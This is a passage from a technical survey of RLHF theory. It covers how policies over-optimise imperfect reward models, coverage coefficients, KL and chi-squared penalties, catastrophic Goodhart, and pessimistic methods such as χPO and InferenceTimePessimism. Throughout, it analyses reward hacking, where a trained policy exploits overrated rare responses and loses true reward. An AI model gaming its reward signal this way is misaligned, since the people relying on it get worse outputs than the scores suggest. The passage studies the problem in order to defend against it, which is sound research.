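$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{1-10^{-6}}\approx1.06\text{ nats}$$

The density ratio for C is then 100,000, meaning that the policy makes this rare response 100,000 times as likely as the reference policy does. Best-of-7 sampling has the same KL divergence from the reference policy, about 1.09 nats by the usual formula, but its density ratio never exceeds 7.

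Song and colleagues describe this as exponential amplification. If a policy is within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ nats of the reference policy and gives a response with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, they calculate that its density ratio can be as large as

$$\exp\left(\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right)$$

For C, this is about 39,000. The exact ratio can be up to $e$ times the formula's value, as it is here. Song and colleagues therefore conjecture that comparator coverage alone cannot give a meaningful guarantee for RLHF with a KL penalty.

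A KL limit provides some protection when errors are bounded, but better average accuracy adds very little to it. If C were a million times rarer, the mean squared error would be a million times smaller, but a policy limited to the same 1.06 nats could still give C 4.5% of the time, down from 10%. This is because the KL divergence needed to give a rare response at a given rate grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

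The penalty can give a stronger guarantee than a limit on the divergence, because the density ratio of its exact optimum is bounded. Cho and Sun show that if every score lies between $-B$ and $B$, the optimal policy's density ratio is at most $e^{2B/\beta}$ for every response. For scores between 0 and 1, the limit is $e^{1/\beta}$. The coverage coefficient can't exceed the largest ratio, so for these scores the average error under the optimal policy is at most $e^{1/(2\beta)}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)$.

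With a root mean squared error of 0.001, this bound is 0.15 at $\beta=0.1$ and 22 at $\beta=0.05$. Errors can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless below about $\beta=0.07$. A strong KL penalty with bounded scores therefore ensures coverage, but this protection weakens exponentially as $\beta$ falls and applies only to the exact optimum. A policy from an imperfect training run can have the same KL divergence as the optimum but a far larger density ratio.

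### Heavy-tailed errors

A limit on KL divergence gives even less protection when errors have no upper limit. The result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), like El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

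The proof raises the probability of a score above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$, which adds about $c$ or more to the average score. As $t$ grows, the KL divergence shrinks to zero. The table below takes $c=10$ and compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$, with an exponential tail, where it is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
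|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10 |

The heavy-tailed case is consistent with the coverage inequality. Its mean squared value is only 3, but the policy in the first row has a coverage coefficient of about a million. That policy's KL divergence is 0.02 nats, so it would appear to have barely moved if measured by KL alone.

If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy gains almost no true reward, because the average of a light-tailed quantity can hardly change when the KL divergence is near zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Despite the name, the policy is about as good as the reference policy.

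They prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit. They acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate independence. For example, an error that is more common among bad responses, like the one on C, is not independent of the true reward.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The score distributions mostly looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

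Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about these particular models, though a different search might find sequences that are both more likely and more overrated.

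Song and colleagues assume that scores are clipped, which would prevent catastrophic Goodhart because it can't occur when scores are bounded. Clipping doesn't fix the problem with C, which already has an error of only 1. Kwa and colleagues note that the policies in their theorem are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may well produce a policy outside that family.

### Is coverage realistic near the reference policy?

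Cho and Sun assume that, for every policy under consideration, the probability of any response is at most a constant multiple of its probability under the reference policy. They call this assumption "practically well-motivated" for modern language models because RLHF usually refines a strong starting model instead of teaching it new abilities, so it seems natural to consider only policies close to the reference policy. They offer no measurements to support this.

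*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), however, cites a plot from an RLHF training run by Bai and colleagues in which the average density ratio exceeded $e^{25}$, or about $7\times10^{10}$. If this is the average over the trained policy's responses, it is that policy's coverage coefficient. The root mean squared error would then have to be below about $4\times10^{-6}$ for the coverage bound to be informative about rewards between 0 and 1. The mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so reaching that accuracy would take at least tens of billions of comparisons.

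KL measurements lead to a similar conclusion. The coverage coefficient is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, because the average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm. A large KL divergence therefore rules out good coverage, though a small one doesn't ensure it. Song and colleagues trained models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to write summaries, and the DPO policies ended up 45 and 69 nats from the reference policy. A hybrid method that also penalises the KL divergence on fresh samples reduced these distances to 27 and 49 nats and won more comparisons. Even 27 nats implies a coefficient of more than $10^{11}$.

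Small changes in the probability of each token can produce numbers this large. Over a response of 200 tokens, 25 nats is an average of 0.125 per token, so the trained policy makes each token it writes only about 13% more likely than the reference policy does. Jiang and Xie call this effect the "curse of horizon", because the limit on the ratio for a whole response is the limit for one step raised to the power of the number of steps. To keep the ratio for a 200-token response below 100, a policy could raise the probability of each token by only about 2.3% on average. A policy can therefore be close to the reference policy on each token but far from it in the sense that matters for the theorems.

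Ye and colleagues also measured an average KL divergence of 456 nats between Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, two of Google's open chat models. This is less relevant to Cho and Sun's claim, since the models differ in size and neither is a refinement of the other. But it matters for the common practice of training one model on comparisons between another model's responses, where coverage may be far too poor from the start.

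Cho and Sun's assumption seems implausible for policies trained by reinforcement learning or DPO at these distances. It is reasonable for their own method on language models, because that method uses best-of-$N$ sampling, which limits the density ratio to at most $N$. Good comparators may also have good coverage. For example, a policy that returned the truly best of 100 draws would have a coefficient of at most 100, and with a root mean squared error of 0.001, its term in the regret bound would be at most 0.01. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that standard language models cover desirable responses on common tasks, which is why drawing more samples helps.

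RLHF can still work at a coefficient of $10^{11}$. Developers train useful policies at such distances, so the errors of real reward models can't be concentrated in the worst possible places. But average accuracy and density ratios no longer guarantee this success, so some other property of the reward model has to explain it.

### Coverage relative to the reward class

One such property could be a structured reward class, which may exclude some patterns of error, such as one confined to C. For this reason, Jiang and Xie also consider coverage relative to the class. For each error that the class permits, they take the ratio of squared error under the policy to squared error on the data, and they define coverage as the largest of these ratios.

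When the reward is linear in a single feature, as in the earlier example, the squared error in the gap between B and C is about 10 times the mean squared error in reward differences. This ratio stays at about 10 as C becomes rarer, while the coefficient based on density ratios grows without limit.

For linear rewards, the bound can be improved further by using the average signed error instead of the average size of the error. The data then need to cover only the policy's average features, as in Zhu and colleagues' guarantee. Jiang and Xie remark that the Cauchy-Schwarz step can be "surprisingly loose" in such cases, because errors of opposite sign cancel.

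A coverage coefficient defined relative to a class of preference functions can stay small even when some density ratio is infinite. This weakens Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic settings, because their theorem uses a class-based coefficient but their measurements are of density ratios and KL divergences. However, the size of the class-based coefficient can't be determined from a density ratio, and for a large neural network it may be just as bad. The coefficient also depends on realisability, so it doesn't reveal the problem in cases like the earlier one of response length.

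### Coverage for every prompt

Most of these conditions also apply to every prompt separately. For average performance this is more than the argument requires. Using Cauchy-Schwarz a second time, over prompts, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi}(x)\,\varepsilon^2_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)}\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal C^{\pi}(x)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x[\varepsilon^2_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)]}$$

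so it is enough to bound the average coefficient. A few bad prompts can still dominate that average. If one prompt in 1,000 has a coefficient of a million, the average is at least 1,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, one can instead leave that prompt out and add 0.001 to the bound on average regret.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, try to avoid comparing two policies. They note that Huang and colleagues' coverage assumption has to hold uniformly over prompts, and ask whether a simpler condition on the reference policy could replace it. In their setting, each response is either good or bad, and the reference policy gives a good response with probability at least $\gamma$. The learner sees training prompts with $k$ responses each, labelled good or bad, and must then pick a good response from $k$ new responses to a new prompt.

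Their main theorem shows that this is possible with a finite amount of data exactly when the class of reward functions has a finite *alignment dimension*. The alignment dimension is the size of the largest set of response pairs, each attached to a prompt, such that the class contains a reward function for every possible choice of which response in each pair is good and which is bad.

The method that achieves this first learns to tell the good response from the bad one in a mixed pair. On a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and returns the candidate with the most wins. If it judges every mixed pair correctly, each good candidate beats every bad one, so a good candidate must have the most wins.

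With $\gamma=0.05$ and a permitted failure rate of 1%, the theorem requires $k=106$ candidates per prompt. The number of training prompts grows like $k^2$ divided by the failure rate, which is about 1.1 million before including constants, logarithmic factors and a further factor for the dimension.

For good-or-bad rewards, the new condition is equivalent to the coverage condition. If the comparator draws from the reference policy's good responses in their usual proportions, its density ratio is at most $1/\gamma$ at every response. Conversely, if a comparator with coefficient $C$ always gives good responses, Cauchy-Schwarz implies that the reference policy gives a good response with probability at least $1/C$. The condition on $\gamma$ must still hold for almost every prompt, so it doesn't remove the uniformity over prompts either.

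Hanneke and colleagues do remove the assumption of an accurate reward model. In one of their examples, the responses are numbered, and on each prompt all responses up to some unknown cutoff are good. The reference policy gives only the last good response and the first bad one, each half the time. A reward model that learns from other prompts to label responses good or bad cannot find the cutoff on a new prompt, so its predictions are wrong half the time on average. A learner that knows this structure can still choose well without accurate rewards by picking the lowest-numbered candidate, which is good whenever any candidate is.

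The theory doesn't yet cover graded rewards learned from pairwise preferences, the usual setting of RLHF. Hanneke and colleagues leave that case open, partly because it is unclear how to measure the quality of the reference policy when there is no sharp line between good and bad responses.

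## Optimisation methods that tolerate reward-model error

Every algorithm's regret depends on how well the data cover the comparator, but a cautious optimiser's regret need not also depend on how well the data cover the policy it returns. In the example with responses A, B and C, such an optimiser can return B instead of C even with the same faulty reward model.

### Pessimism removes the overrating term

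Pessimism replaces $\hat r$ with a cautious estimate $\underline r$ that is lower where data are scarce. Suppose that $\underline r$ never exceeds the true reward. In the three-term decomposition of regret, the overrating term is then at most 0. The optimisation gap is also at most 0 if the policy maximises $\underline r$ exactly, which leaves

$$\text{regret}\le\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[r^*(x,y)-\underline r(x,y)\right]$$

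Only the comparator's responses appear in this bound, so only the comparator needs coverage.

Knowing the root mean squared error $\varepsilon$, which is 0.001 in the example, is enough to construct such an estimate. A response $y$ with probability $\mu(y)$ and error $e(y)$ contributes $\mu(y)e(y)^2$ to the mean squared error, so the size of its error is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\mu(y)}$. Subtracting that amount from each score gives an estimate that is never too high.

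| Response | Score | Amount subtracted | Cautious score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.0014 | 0.4986 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.0014 | 0.8986 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The optimiser now picks B and has no regret. But the same caution would make it miss the best response if C really were worth 1, because C's cautious score would still be 0.

Subtracting a separate amount from each response doesn't work for free text. A typical long response, with a probability of $10^{-60}$ or less, would lose at least $10^{27}$ points. It is better to be cautious about whole policies, which can spread their probability over many rare responses. By the coverage inequality, the quantity

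$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi}(x)}$$

never exceeds the true expected reward of $\pi$. The policy that maximises it has a regret of at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}(x)}$ against any comparator, which is within a factor of 8 of the lower bound that holds for every algorithm. This bound doesn't assume anything about the coverage of the chosen policy, because the objective already subtracts enough to allow for poor coverage.

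### Training a reward model to be cautious

One can also build the caution into the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. It looks for a reward function that fits the recorded comparisons but gives a low score to the policy that exploits it:

$$\min_r\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\Big)+\kappa\,\mathcal L(r)$$

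Here $\pi_r$ is the best-of-$n$ policy that uses $r$ to choose among its candidates, $\mathcal L(r)$ is the usual loss on the comparisons, and $\kappa$ sets how much the fit matters. The formula subtracts the reference policy's score because otherwise $r$ could fall by the same amount everywhere without changing any predicted comparison. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the comparisons.
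2. For each prompt in a batch, draw $n$ responses and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
3. Adjust the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a response from the reference policy, while still fitting the comparisons in the batch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the updated reward model.
5. Optimise a policy against the final reward model, without a KL penalty.

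If a response like C turns up in step 2, its score can be lowered with almost no loss of fit to the comparison data, because hardly any comparisons involve it. B's score can't fall far, because many comparisons support it. But best-of-64 sampling draws a one-in-a-million response for only about 1 prompt in 16,000, so PET mostly corrects overrating that moderate optimisation can find.

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the comparator policy, with coverage measured relative to the reward class. It assumes that the class contains the true reward and that training solves the minimisation exactly. Both the comparator and the resulting policy must be best-of-$n$ policies, so the theorem doesn't apply if step 5 uses reinforcement learning.

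Their experiments do test that case. They trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset, and another language model judged the results against summaries written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

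The pessimistic reward model made the KL penalty unnecessary, but the resulting policy was hardly better than one trained in the usual way. The gain was clearer in a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the method scored 98.3 and the best alternative, DPO, scored 95.0.

A KL divergence of 114 nats implies a coverage coefficient of at least $e^{114}$, or about $10^{49}$. A penalty based on density ratios would have ruled out this policy. Training a cautious reward model can permit it, because such training uses the structure of the reward class. The training can lower a response's score only if the model still fits the labels on related responses.

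### Why a chi-squared penalty fits squared error

Maximising the policy-level objective directly requires knowing $\varepsilon$, and the square root is awkward to optimise. A simpler objective penalises the coverage coefficient itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathcal C^{\pi}(x)$$

Up to a constant, this is a penalty on the chi-squared divergence. Since the maximiser $\hat\pi$ does at least as well on this objective as the comparator, the regret decomposition gives

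$$\text{regret}\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathcal C^{\pi^*}+\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\hat\pi}}-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathcal C^{\hat\pi}\right)$$

The bracket is the possible overrating of the chosen policy minus the penalty on it. The penalty grows linearly with the coverage coefficient, but the possible overrating grows only with the coefficient's square root, so the bracket never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}}$, the total is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}}$, the same bound as before.

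With a KL penalty, the bracket would have no such limit, because a small KL divergence is compatible with an enormous coverage coefficient.

The optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $\max\{(\hat r(x,y)-\lambda)/\beta,\,0\}$, where the threshold $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This factor grows linearly with the score above $\lambda$, whereas the factor under a KL penalty grows exponentially. The next table shows how often each optimal policy gives response C in the example.

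| β | Probability of C, KL penalty | Probability of C, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00001 |
| 0.005 | 0.999 | 0.00002 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.001 |

A KL penalty with $\beta=0.02$ would also have worked here, since the policy would then produce C only 0.03% of the time. But the policy goes from safe to useless over a small range of $\beta$, and nobody knows in advance where that range lies.

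Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, illustrate the difference with an example that has four responses and $n$ comparisons. Half the time, the reference policy gives a baseline response worth 0.5, and most of the rest of the time it gives a response worth 0. It gives each of the two other responses with probability $1/(2n)$, and one of these is worth 1 and the other 0. The data may well contain neither of these two, in which case the labels can't be used to tell which is better, and the reward model may swap their values.

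When $n=1000$ and the swap happens, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$ gives the bad rare response 96% of the time and has a regret of 0.48 against the baseline. The probability of the baseline response falls from 50% to 4%, even though the data contain that response and the reward model scores it correctly. The paper suggests that this may help explain why DPO sometimes lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. With a chi-squared penalty of $\beta=0.03$ instead, the bad response has a probability of about 1% and the regret is below 0.01.

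A KL penalty with $\beta=0.14$ brings the regret in this example down to 0.03, so the paper uses a more elaborate construction to show that a KL penalty can fail at every strength.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

The main proposal in Huang and colleagues' paper on chi-squared penalties is a modified form of DPO called chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO. Let $z$ be the density ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. DPO takes $\beta\log z$ as the implied reward, and χPO takes

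$$\beta\,(z+\log z)$$

χPO also clips the difference in implied reward between the two responses, but its training loss is otherwise the same as DPO's. For $\beta=0.1$, a policy that makes a response 100 times more likely implies a reward increase of 0.46 under DPO and 10.4 under χPO. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the χPO increase is impossible, so a χPO policy that fits the rewards well can't raise a response's probability nearly that much. The density ratio of the ideal χPO policy is at most of order $1+1/\beta$, compared with $e^{1/\beta}$ for DPO.

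The logarithm in the new formula corresponds to an added KL penalty. A pure chi-squared penalty gives some responses a probability of exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover their rewards from the policy. The KL penalty keeps every probability positive, and its weight can be any positive number without changing the guarantee.

For $n$ comparisons, the regret of χPO is at most of order

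$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $V_{\max}$ bounds the implied reward gap between any two responses. The exponential factor comes from Bradley-Terry, as in the earlier bounds. The theorem assumes that the class contains the ideal penalised policy. It also requires the bound $V_{\max}$ to hold for every pair of responses, but this limits the size of the implied rewards and not their errors.

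Pessimistic methods require a numerical reward. If preferences can be circular, as some real ones are, the goal can instead be a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove in the same paper that data covering such a policy are not enough to find one. They construct two preference models and show that any algorithm falls short by at least 1/8 on one of them, however much data it has, even though the winning policy's density ratio never exceeds 2. An iterative version of χPO can handle circular preferences if the data also cover strong opponents.

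They tested χPO against DPO on TL;DR summaries, again with a 1-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods perform about equally at the usual setting for DPO (first row), but χPO does much better when the penalty is weak or training is long. When Xu and colleagues re-implemented χPO, it won 39.2% of comparisons with human summaries, against 38.8% for DPO. So χPO seems to protect against a badly chosen setting rather than improve the best result.

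### What best-of-N guarantees

Best-of-$N$ sampling has no explicit penalty, but limiting $N$ has a similar effect. Its density ratio never exceeds $N$, so neither does its coverage coefficient, and its overrating term is at most $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)$. Huang and colleagues prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, for large enough $N$ and up to a constant,

$$\text{regret}\lesssim\frac{R_{\max}\,\mathcal C^{\pi^*}(x)\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}(x))}{N}+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)$$

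The first term falls as $N$ grows, because more candidates are likelier to include one as good as the comparator's. The second term rises, because they are also likelier to include an overrated response. The $N$ that balances them gives

$$\text{regret}\lesssim\left(R_{\max}\,\mathcal C^{\pi^*}(x)\,\varepsilon^2_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}(x))\right)^{1/3}$$

This bound shrinks like $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^{2/3}$, more slowly than the lower bound for all algorithms, which shrinks like $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$. A better proof can't close the gap, because for every $N$ there is a problem with a well-covered comparator on which best-of-$N$ has regret of order $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The hard problem may depend on $N$, so the theorem shows that no $N$ chosen from the error and the coverage alone can guarantee a faster rate.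 It doesn't rule out that someone who can measure true reward on the task at hand could find an $N$ that does better.

The rate improves if the comparator's largest density ratio, $\mathcal C^{\pi^*}_\infty$, is bounded as well as its average. An $N$ slightly above $\mathcal C^{\pi^*}_\infty$ is then enough, and the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}_\infty\,\varepsilon^2_{\mathrm{RM}}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}})}$.

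### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues give another sampling algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, which applies the chi-squared penalty without any training. It has a penalty strength $\beta$ as well as a number of samples $N$:

1. Draw $N$ responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ for which the average of $\max\{(\hat r(x,y)-\lambda)/\beta,\,0\}$ over these responses is 1.
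3. Draw another $N$ responses and consider them one at a time.
4. Accept each with probability $(\hat r(x,y)-\lambda)/(R_{\max}-\lambda)$, or never if its score is below $\lambda$, and return the first one accepted.
5. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the reference policy.

In the A, B, C example with $\beta=0.01$, the threshold is about 0.88. The algorithm never accepts A, accepts B one time in six, and always accepts C. It stops at the first response it accepts, after about 12 draws on average, so it rarely draws C and returns it about 12 times in a million. A larger $N$ does not raise this figure. Best-of-$N$ with a million samples returns C 63% of the time, because it compares all the candidates before choosing.

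The guarantee is

$$\text{regret}\lesssim\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}(x)\,\varepsilon^2_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)}+\beta\,\mathcal C^{\pi^*}(x)+\frac{\varepsilon^2_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)}{\beta}$$

once $N$ is at least of order $R_{\max}/\beta$, up to a logarithmic factor. With the best $\beta$, the right-hand side is of order $\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}(x)\,\varepsilon^2_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)}$, which matches the lower bound.

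The bounds below, with constants dropped, are for a root mean squared error of 0.01, a coverage coefficient of 16 and a reward range of 1.

| Method | Condition on the comparator | Samples | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, best N | Average density ratio of 16 | About 380 | 0.19 |
| Best-of-N, N too large | Average density ratio of 16 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Best-of-N, best N | Largest density ratio of 16 | About 74 | 0.09 |
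| InferenceTimePessimism, best β | Average density ratio of 16 | About 400 or more, times a logarithmic factor | 0.04 |

Since the constants are missing, the gap between 0.19 and 0.04 is only a rough guide. The ratio between the two bounds grows as the reward model improves. With an error of 0.001, they are about 0.05 and 0.004.

Huang and colleagues call the algorithm scaling-monotonic, meaning that its guarantee holds however large $N$ becomes. If the algorithm does better than its bound at a small $N$, more samples can still make its performance worse, though never worse than the bound.

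The same accept-or-reject method could produce the KL-penalised policy, but it would need on the order of $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ samples. At $\beta=0.0025$, the best value in the example above, that is $e^{400}$ samples instead of about 400.

### Results on mathematics questions

Huang and colleagues compared the two sampling methods on about 1,000 grade-school problems from GSM8K, 512 harder ones from the MATH dataset, and about 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They tested several open language models as reference policies, each with four open reward models. For each question they generated about 20,000 responses, then repeatedly drew subsets and ran both methods on each subset. The next table gives the change in accuracy with Mistral-7B as the reference policy, as a percentage of that policy's accuracy. Best-of-$N$ used $N=8192$, and InferenceTimePessimism used the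 best $\beta$ they found.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | +4.2 ± 1.8 | −12.1 ± 2.0 | +10.3 ± 6.5 | −20.1 ± 8.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +25.4 ± 1.9 | +22.5 ± 2.1 | +46.2 ± 8.4 | +47.5 ± 9.1 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +57.3 ± 1.8 | +58.3 ± 1.9 | +129.6 ± 11.6 | +133.1 ± 12.2 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +53.2 ± 1.8 | +63.7 ± 1.8 | +91.4 ± 9.4 | +102.1 ± 10.3 |

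With the weakest reward model, best-of-$N$ produced worse answers than the reference policy, and pessimism prevented this. Pessimism reduced the gain from best-of-$N$ with the largest reward model. On one GSM8K problem that the researchers examined closely, the largest model scored the best correct answer above every incorrect one, so increasing $N$ could only help and pessimism was unnecessary.

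The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but fixed $N$ at a large value. They attribute the similar performance of well-tuned best-of-$N$ to the fact that each answer in these tasks is simply right or wrong. The ideal policy draws from the correct answers, so its largest and average density ratios are equal, and best-of-$N$ is already near-optimal in that case. They expect a larger difference with finer grading, such as judging whether a whole proof is correct, but they didn't test this. A trial on 128 open-ended questions from AlpacaEval was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

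### Choosing the penalty without knowing the error

The best $\beta$ is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}}$, but a developer knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $\mathcal C^{\pi^*}$. Pessimism might therefore seem just to replace an unknown accuracy with an unknown setting of $\beta$.

The theory gives some reassurance, because moderate mistakes cost little. If $\beta$ is $k$ times its best value, the bound derived above for the exact chi-squared policy becomes

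$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}}\left(1+\frac k2+\frac1{2k}\right)$$

With an error of 0.01 and a coverage coefficient of 16, the regret bound is 0.08 at the best $\beta$, 0.09 if $\beta$ is too large or too small by a factor of 2, and 0.24 if it is off by a factor of 10. A developer who knows the error but not the coverage can set $\beta=\varepsilon$, which gives a bound of 0.125 in this example. With this choice, the bound grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient rather than its square root.

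In experiments, χPO kept a win rate of about 50% when $\beta$ fell by a factor of ten, while DPO's collapsed. Huang and colleagues found that InferenceTimePessimism over-optimised less than best-of-$N$ across a range of $\beta$, but they typically had to tune $\beta$ to avoid over-optimisation entirely. Part of the decline in performance at small $\beta$ came from a shortcut in their experiments, which returned the best-of-$N$ answer whenever the algorithm accepted no answer.

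That answers only part of the objection, because the setting still has to be tuned, even if this is easier, and the researchers tuned it using known correct answers. Huang and colleagues say in their work on χPO that it is unclear how to choose the ideal $\beta$ from the data, because it depends on the coverage and true reward of policies that nobody has measured. In practice, developers can try a few values and have people judge the results, which is a much smaller task than making the reward model accurate everywhere.

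### A reward model that is only correlated with the true reward

All these guarantees still require a small $\varepsilon$. If the aim is only to improve on the reference policy, it is enough for the reward model to be correlated with the true reward. Let $\rho>0$ be the correlation between $\hat r$ and $r^*$ over the reference policy's responses to a prompt, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations. One can then write $\hat r$ as $\rho$ times $r^*$ plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with $r^*$. By Cauchy-Schwarz, moving to a policy $\pi$ changes the average of the remainder by at most $\sqrt{\mathcal C^\pi-1}$, so

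$$\text{gain in true reward}\ge\frac1\rho\left(\text{gain in score}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(\mathcal C^{\pi}-1)}\right)$$

The right-hand side is 0 for the reference policy, so maximising it can't cause the kind of reward hacking that leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. The penalty is again based on the chi-squared divergence, but its strength now depends on the correlation instead of the squared error. Multiplying all the scores by 10 or adding a constant to them doesn't change the right-hand side.

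With $\rho=0.9$, a policy that has a coverage coefficient of 2 and raises the score by 0.8 standard deviations must raise the true reward by at least 0.4. With any positive correlation, a small enough move towards higher scores raises the true reward. But the improvement may be very small, and the bound doesn't show how far the policy remains from a good comparator.

Strong optimisation can be unsafe even when the correlation is high. In the A, B, C example, $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ is about 0.005. For the policy that always answers B, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.995 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1. The policy that always answers C has a coverage coefficient of a million, so the penalty is 5 standard deviations while the score rises by 1.5. The bound therefore allows a loss of 3.5, which is also the actual loss.

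### Errors that multiply during generation

Unlike the reward models discussed so far, which score complete responses, a process verifier scores partial ones, so it can guide a language model as it generates text. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study how accurate the verifier must be.

The goal is to sample responses with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\tau(x,y)$. The weight $\tau$ can be $e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}$, which gives the KL-penalised policy, or 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest. The ideal verifier returns the value $V^*$ of a partial response, which is the average of $\tau$ over completions sampled from the reference policy. If these values are exact, sampling each token in proportion to its reference probability times the value of the extended text produces responses with exactly the target distribution.

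Such guidance can save a lot of computation, because accepting or rejecting only complete responses of $H$ tokens can take $2^H$ draws, even if the target policy at most doubles the probability of each token.

With an approximate verifier, however, small errors compound as responses get longer. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the reference policy generates the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and a response is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The verifier is exact except that it overrates every partial response ending in *a* by a factor of $1+\varepsilon_V$. With $\varepsilon_V=0.1$, guided sampling chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. For 10 letters, the total variation distance between the resulting distribution and the correct one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, is about 0.06. It rises to about 0.55 for 1,000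 letters and about 0.98 for 10,000.

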